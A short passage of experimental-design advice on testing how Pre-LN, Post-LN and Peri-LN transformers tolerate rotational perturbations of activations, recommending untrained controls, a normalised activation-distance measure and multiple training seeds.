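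The comparison also needs a control for each architecture, an untrained copy with random weights. Janiak and colleagues found no stable regions in untrained transformers, but an untrained Post-LN model could still make a perturbation fade through repeated normalisation. The architecture alone may explain the tolerance if both copies tolerate the same rotation, but if the trained copy tolerates a much larger one, training has added to the tolerance. KL divergence is a poor measure for this control because an untrained model gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. The distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations in a late layer, divided by the usual distance between activations from unrelated texts, would work for both copies.

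The experimenter should also train at least two copies of each architecture from different random starting weights. If the plateaus of two otherwise identical Pre-LN models end at 35 and 42 degrees, a five-degree difference between Pre-LN and Peri-LN models is not evidence that normalisation affects plateau length.
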